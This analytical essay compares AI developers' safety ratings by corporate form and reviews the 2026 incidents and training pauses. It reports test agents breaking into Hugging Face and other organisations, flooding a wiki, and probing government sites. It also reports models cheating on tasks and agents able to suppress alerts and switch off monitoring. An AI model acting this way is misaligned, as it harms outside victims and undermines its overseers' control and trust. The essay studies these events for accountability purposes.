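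Most of the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, supplemented by a survey. The institute cannot verify the companies' claims and admits that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. This probably makes the grades harsher for everyone. It could also favour companies whose leaders talk about the same dangers, since one indicator rewards this.

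### Scores by legal form

| Legal form | Scores | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation with a trust | Anthropic 2.66 | 2.66 | One company only |
| Charity in control of a public benefit corporation | OpenAI 2.28 | 2.28 | One company only |
| Part of a larger ordinary company | Google DeepMind 2.01, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| Ordinary company on its own | Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

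Anthropic's grade was a C+, the highest of the nine, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The two companies with a mission lock average 2.47, and the seven without one average 0.93. If the ranking were random, the two would take the top two places only one time in 36, so luck is a poor explanation. But the scores of those seven differ by up to 1.68 points, more than the 1.54 points between the two averages. Meta and xAI are each under their founder's voting control, yet Meta scored twice as high as xAI, which had ranked above it six months earlier.

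### What else could explain the gap

The companies' home countries account for part of the gap. None of the four companies from China and France has a lock, and all four scored below 0.9. Excluding them raises the average for ordinary companies to 1.33 and narrows the gap from 1.54 to 1.14. The institute acknowledges that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare, because binding rules in China cover some of what voluntary policies cover in the United States.

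Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a developer stops users from training away a model's safeguards, and preventing that is very hard once users have the weights. But Mistral also has no published safety framework, which a company can write even if it releases open weights.

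The founders' beliefs may explain more of the gap than country does. The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also the ones whose founders sought a lock because they worried about advanced AI. Comparing only these three reduces the selection effect. DeepMind, whose founders never got their lock, scored 0.46 below the average of the other two, less than a third of the original gap.

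Some of that remaining gap comes from Google's conduct rather than DeepMind's. The graders contrasted Demis Hassabis's public statements about risk with Google's behaviour on policy, which they found largely uncooperative. Ownership could plausibly explain this, because the parent company decides how to lobby. However, the graders also criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, and a charity controlled OpenAI throughout.

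Scores also depend on a company's willingness to disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, ahead of the four that didn't. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. It also gives the graders more to credit, since a company gets zero points for any part of its whistleblowing policy on which the staff find no information. A large policy department makes it easier to answer the survey's 35 questions.

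### Legal structure as part of the score

The index also includes legal form in its score, since one of the four governance indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", measures whether a company's legal setup lets it put safety before profit. Using the total score to show that locks make developers safer is therefore partly circular.

The institute made this worse by telling graders in its guidance that ordinary company structures may "legally compel management to prioritize shareholder returns" despite significant risks to society. It also described public benefit corporation status as a binding constraint that can override financial pressure. Both claims are overstated, because the law gives the boards of both kinds of company wide discretion.

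The graders' evidence was also uneven. They received several paragraphs on OpenAI's structure but only the words "For-profit company" for Meta, with no mention of Mark Zuckerberg's control of the shareholder vote.

The circularity does not determine the order of the top three developers. Their governance grades were B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and C- for Google DeepMind. Without the governance domain, Anthropic would score 2.5 to 2.6, OpenAI about 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.0 to 2.1. The other three governance indicators all concern whistleblowing, where an ordinary company can do just as well. The institute scored the quality of Google's whistleblowing policy at 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4.

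### OpenAI before and after its restructuring

Earlier editions allow a before-and-after comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July of that year, used evidence from before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Seven companies appear in both summer editions:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
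| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

OpenAI's score rose by 0.18, the same as the average rise among the other companies excluding xAI. The estimated effect of the restructuring is therefore about zero, using the same difference-in-differences method as for nursing homes. Including xAI raises the estimate to +0.13.

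Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that OpenAI also came second in the December 2025 edition, published just after the restructuring. Its grade fell from a C+ in that edition to a C in 2026. The fall may have been tiny, because a C+ seems to start at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 0.02 below that in 2026.

This is weak evidence that the restructuring was harmless. The charity stayed in control, so the change in legal form was smaller than OpenAI had first planned. The evidence also ended a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a few months may be too little time for new incentives to change how a company works.

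The index changed between summer 2025 and summer 2026. It grew from 33 indicators to 37, and the two newest cover major safety incidents and military use. The institute moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing, so legal structure became one of four governance indicators instead of one of five. Only four of the seven graders in 2026 had been on the six-person panel of summer 2025. The list of companies also grew, from six in 2024 to nine in 2026, which makes changes in rank harder to interpret than changes in score.

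Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B between the two summers, although the institute described the company's structure as unchanged and Anthropic had since published a whistleblowing policy. A change of that size in OpenAI's grade would therefore not show that its new structure was better or worse.

### xAI's decline

xAI's fall looks at first like a warning about abandoning a lock, but the dates don't fit. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, before the institute published its first index. It was an ordinary company in every edition, so losing the status cannot easily explain a decline that came later.

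The benefit corporation label may still have affected xAI's grades. In July 2025 xAI received a C- for governance, the same as OpenAI. The public didn't learn until August that xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status, so the graders probably believed it still had it. By 2026 they knew it didn't, and its governance grade was an F. If the label caused some of that fall, the graders were reacting to a change made before they gave the C-.

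Other changes explain the decline at least as well. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. xAI then did not return the institute's survey, which it had always answered before, and its grade for information sharing fell from C+ to D. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to F, after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. The new indicator for major incidents would have given those reports more weight.

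### Weakened pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous:

- Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements according to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
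- Meta also retreated from its commitments.

Of these four companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have a mission lock. If locks protected safety promises against competition, these two should have kept their promises when Google and Meta did not. Both also gave way, though they may have resisted longer or given up less, which the index does not measure.

The five companies missing from the list are no more reliable than those on it. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework, so they had no detailed pledge to weaken. xAI has published one, but states only that it "may" temporarily shut down a dangerous system.

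One grader warned that if every developer is allowed to relax its rules when others do, all could end up with lower standards. The race model described earlier supports this concern, because a team that expects its rivals to cut precautions has more reason to cut its own.

### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the promises in twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% to 100%, and four groups of criteria counted equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers gave the initial scores, two more checked them, and the team published its reasons for every score.

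Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

Oversight bodies also raise these scores directly. Anthropic received 75% on one criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because its policy required the company to share deployment decisions and the supporting safety reports with the trustees before deployment. No other company scored above 10% on that criterion. OpenAI received 90% on another criterion for its Safety and Security Committee.

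An ordinary company can earn this kind of credit too. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also received 90% for board oversight, because its board or risk committee makes the final decision. G42 received the same score for its internal governance board and its promise of yearly external audits. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score deserves some caution.

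Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 29% and Meta and Google DeepMind with 23% each. G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The two companies with locks would still hold the top two places, so the credit for oversight bodies does not explain their lead.

The bigger weakness is that the study scored only the frameworks' wording, not whether developers followed them. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The study also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained a pledge to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI already had clauses letting them judge their safeguards against competitors' practices, so their retreat from firm pledges had begun before 2026.

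### Openness about the models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, from training data to how people use it. Outsiders need this information to check a company's safety claims, but a high score doesn't show that its model is safe.

Companies with mission locks do much less well on transparency. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports a ranking in which Anthropic and OpenAI both landed in the middle, along with Amazon, Google and Meta. IBM, an ordinary company, came first with 95 points out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, so a company's customers seem to matter more to its transparency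 than its legal form does.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of this fall is probably artificial, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder. Comparing the six companies scored every year is more useful, since all six faced the same changes. Among them, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and Meta fell from first to last (Stanford, 2025). The researchers scored OpenAI's o3 model, which was on sale before the restructuring, so OpenAI's relative decline happened under the old structure, when its charity had more legal power than it has now.

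A company's score also depends on the effort it puts into its own report. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports on Anthropic and five others. Companies that wrote their own tended to score considerably higher, so Anthropic might have scored higher if it had written its own.

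### Where the ratings agree

| Developer | Safety Index 2026 | Safety framework | Transparency 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Middle |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | None published | Not rated |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | None published | Bottom half |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None published | Bottom half |
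| Mistral | 0.33 | None published | 18 points |

The Safety Index and the frameworks study both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but the two ratings are not independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel decided the grades. The Transparency Index is more independent, and it shows no advantage for the two companies with locks over Google or Meta. xAI scores poorly on all three ratings.

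A newer tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests the models themselves on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score on a task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, including 0.8% for OpenAI's best model and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%.

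On another benchmark, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. Google did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases against its two strongest models. Anthropic's models came close behind. Google did very badly on one test and came first on the other, which suggests that results depend a great deal on the model and the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a different line from the models that resisted the attacks.

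Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so he has a conflict of interest when his company ranks OpenAI first. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia but reported that an Nvidia model was the easiest to manipulate, which is a mild sign of independence.

### The developers nobody rates

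None of the three ratings covers a university, a non-profit institute or a state body. The only charity in them is the one that controls OpenAI, a company with investors and large revenue. The ratings therefore cannot show whether a non-profit without investors is safer than a company, or whether a state is safer than either.

The ratings omit these developers mostly for practical reasons. The Future of Life Institute uses a public leaderboard to choose companies with highly capable models, and adds at least one from each of three continents. The SaferAI researchers scored only developers that had published a framework, which excluded Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and five companies that had promised one. Scoring all six at zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. G42 comes closest to a state developer because its chairman has a role in the UAE government, but it is a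 company with outside investors.

Academic developers would be easiest to add to the Transparency Index. The Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss universities would probably score well because they are so open about their models. The Safety Index would suit them less, because they might lose points for having no framework for catastrophic risks that their models are too weak to pose, and for releasing weights that anyone can retrain. A low score would then be weak evidence of how carefully a university would handle a frontier model.

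## Incidents and pauses of 2026 compared across developers

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Each had to decide whom to tell and what to stop. These decisions are better evidence of how a developer behaves than the wording of its safety framework, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers themselves.

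### What happened and who noticed

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's account of the Australian incident comes from California's complaint against OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions Meta's incident in one sentence and lists none at Google, though Google may have had some.

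| Developer and form | What happened | When the developer knew | How it became public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: charity in control of a PBC | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July | A team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | Locked away the main model, paused training, extended monitoring |
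| OpenAI | Models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June | Unclear | Public by November, when California's complaint described it | Says it notified affected organisations |
| Anthropic: PBC with a trust | Three models broke into three organisations during tests, the first in April | 24 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Halted cyber tests, contacted the victims, approached METR for a review |
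| Meta: founder voting control | A model accessed outside organisations during tests | Unclear | Meta disclosed it | Unclear |
| Google: part of Alphabet | No incident in eWeek's list | | | |

OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice their incidents but disclosed them fairly quickly once they understood what had happened. The first signs at OpenAI appeared eight weeks before its disclosure. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what another team had seen, and OpenAI restarted its tests days before the attack. Anthropic missed its earliest incident for about three months. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, so that announcement seems to have led Anthropic to discover its own failures.

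The failures look similar despite the companies' different legal forms. OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing models with reduced safeguards, and neither was monitoring the tests that went wrong live. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links a single testing contractor, Irregular, to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Part-time directors or trustees would rarely know which tests are monitored live, so it is not surprising that mission locks failed to prevent these incidents.

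Anthropic's explanation also became less favourable to itself over time. On 30 July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). By 31 August it had added two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment "of this severity". A developer's first report of its own failure is probably slightly too favourable to the developer.

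Outside researchers reported one OpenAI incident before the company did. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

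### Who paused, and when

Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI described its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and an earlier one in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers Anthropic's most recent step. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns as reasons for delaying Meta's Muse model.

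| Developer | Step | Stated reason | Known cost | Before or after public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Undid some training in February; froze changes to training environments in April | Models were learning to cheat on tasks | Three days of training; about a month without changes | Before |
| OpenAI | Withdrew an internal model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure in internal use | Not published | Before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack |
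| Anthropic | Halted cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning from July | Making test and training environments secure | Several weeks for some training | Tests stopped after OpenAI's disclosure, a week before its own |
| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; held back its largest planned run | Security, monitoring and evidence of alignment | "Great cost", no sum given | After |
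| OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models in September | Need for additional safeguards | Competitive cost, no sum given | Hours after a new disclosure |
| OpenAI | Shelved the release of its next Astra model | It did not keep within the scope of its tasks | Not published | After the summer's incidents |
| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | Not published | Reported after |
| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's training from November to January | Higher standards of security and alignment | At least six weeks | After |

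The steps taken before the incidents became public are the best evidence that a developer will slow down without outside pressure. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments and reinstated them only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. But it described these steps publicly only on 31 August, when it had a reason to present its record well. The steps may also have served its commercial interests, since a model that cheats during training is a worse product.

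Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. This suggests that managers may have acted without an order from the Safety and Security Committee, though it does not rule one out. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run on 26 August. The monitoring it introduced will be a greater burden in the long run than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a test uses, while a two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year.

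The cause of OpenAI's September pause is less clear. It was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The business site Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, also mentions an agent that reached a public chatbot during training and exposed users' images. If the chatbot incident led to the pause, OpenAI may have acted on a problem it found itself. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but at the end of November TechCrunch was still asking whether the pause had ended.

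Anthropic's six-week delay is the most interesting case because the company said no specific incident had caused it. Dario Amodei called the delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. However, METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic's average speed over a year would fall only from 2 to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

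Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after its stock-market debut. Investors did not obviously punish the decision, although a single day's price can move for many reasons. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause alone in February, so the delay was more cautious than its policy required. WPXI credits Amodei with the announcement and does not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

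Other developers seem to have paused less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August, before the report of Meta's own delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that is weak evidence by itself. xAI and the Chinese developers have shown no public sign of a comparable pause.

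The two developers with mission locks announced most of the pauses. But they also published the most about their incidents, and OpenAI had the worst known incident. A developer that has just lost control of hundreds of agents has more to repair than one that hasn't, regardless of who appoints its board.

### Pressure from officials, laws and outside testers

State attorneys general can act against a developer of any legal form. California sued OpenAI under consumer and nuisance law, and in September its attorney general said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission, the American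 consumer protection agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also covers powerful models regardless of who owns the developer. Shortly before the bill passed, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that it would require developers to publish safety policies, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The article lists no requirement for an outside audit. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice.

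A reporting deadline helps only after a developer recognises an incident. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident one day after linking it to its own agents, well within a 15-day deadline, but eight weeks after a team had seen the first signs. A stricter deadline would not have fixed the poor communication between its teams.

The White House accord of 29 September goes further in its written terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no fine.

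In November, OpenAI admitted four outside evaluators and said that this supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research tests whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
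- Goodfire examines models while they are still in training.

Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can question staff. They can learn far more than a customer could, enough to discover some broken promises. But OpenAI selected the evaluators, and ITPro mentions no power to stop a release. Goodfire works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. The selection of Transluce is more reassuring, because in September Transluce had reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI tried to hack the US education department's website, a claim OpenAI did not confirm.

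Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff, which led to the estimate that Anthropic's development speed had doubled. This finding is somewhat unflattering for a company calling for a slower pace.

Developers and their leaders also try to influence the rules that will bind them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the gift was personal. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a group that opposes federal laws overriding state ones. Both companies have mission locks, but these donations went to groups on different sides of the debate over AI regulation.

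### Does pressure explain conduct better than ownership?

Outside pressure explains the timing of many of OpenAI's decisions well. The company promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour the day after researchers exposed the wiki episode, and published them on 16 September, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. It announced the four evaluators the same week California sued. An investor-owned company under similar scrutiny would have had similar reasons to act.

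However, the accord was not solely responsible for outside evaluation. Amodei had proposed evaluators with employee-like access earlier in September, in an essay that Altman supported. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it too, so public support for a slower pace extended beyond developers with locks.

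Pressures on all developers also cannot explain why they behaved differently. Google and xAI signed the same accord as OpenAI and Anthropic but announced no similar pause. The difference probably comes partly from how much pressure each company faced, as OpenAI's agents had attacked a well-known company and Anthropic had admitted to three break-ins. Neither shared nor company-specific pressure explains Anthropic's November delay especially well, since it came four months after the admission and nobody had required it.

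Leadership and staff may explain that delay better. Amodei had spent months arguing for a slower pace, and many Anthropic employees had signed a letter calling for coordination. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. A mission lock might help attract such employees, but the founders' reputation could do so just as well.

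OpenAI and Anthropic both now argue that voluntary restraint is not enough. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, and it wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model helps to build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. Both companies would have less need for such rules if their mission locks protected them from competition.

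Their proposals may also serve their own interests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that large developers would write rules that only they can afford to follow, and that Amodei says nothing about who would restrain the regulator. These objections are reasons to examine a law's details, but they do not show that voluntary pauses would work instead.

On balance, outside pressure explains OpenAI's conduct after July better than its legal form does. The evidence that this is true of developers in general is weaker, because the comparison includes only a few developers and they faced very unequal pressure.

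### Incidents that nobody counts

According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control during testing, while Anthropic's July review found three incidents. These counts can't be used to compare how dangerous the two developers' models are, because OpenAI's covers several kinds of loss of control, while Anthropic's covers only break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic separately found flawed test environments that its models had made use of without compromising anything outside.

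Anthropic published the number of test runs it had checked, which is rare and useful. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If another developer had the same rate and checked 10,000 runs, it would have about a 65% chance of finding no incidents. Without a similar figure from Google, the absence of a known incident there is only weak evidence that its models are safer.

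Suppose one developer checks all of its million runs and finds 40 break-ins, a rate of one in 25,000. Another has ten break-ins in 100,000 runs but checks only a tenth of those runs, so it finds one. The second developer's models break in two and a half times as often per run, but it reports one incident while the first reports 40.

Even knowing how many runs each developer made would not fully settle the comparison, because some tests are much more likely than others to lead to a break-in. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A developer that gives its models easier tasks may see fewer incidents even if its models are no safer.

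The comparison includes no universities, non-profit institutes or state bodies, perhaps partly because they do less of this kind of testing. Companies that monitor heavily can also miss incidents. Scripps News, citing California's complaint, reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.
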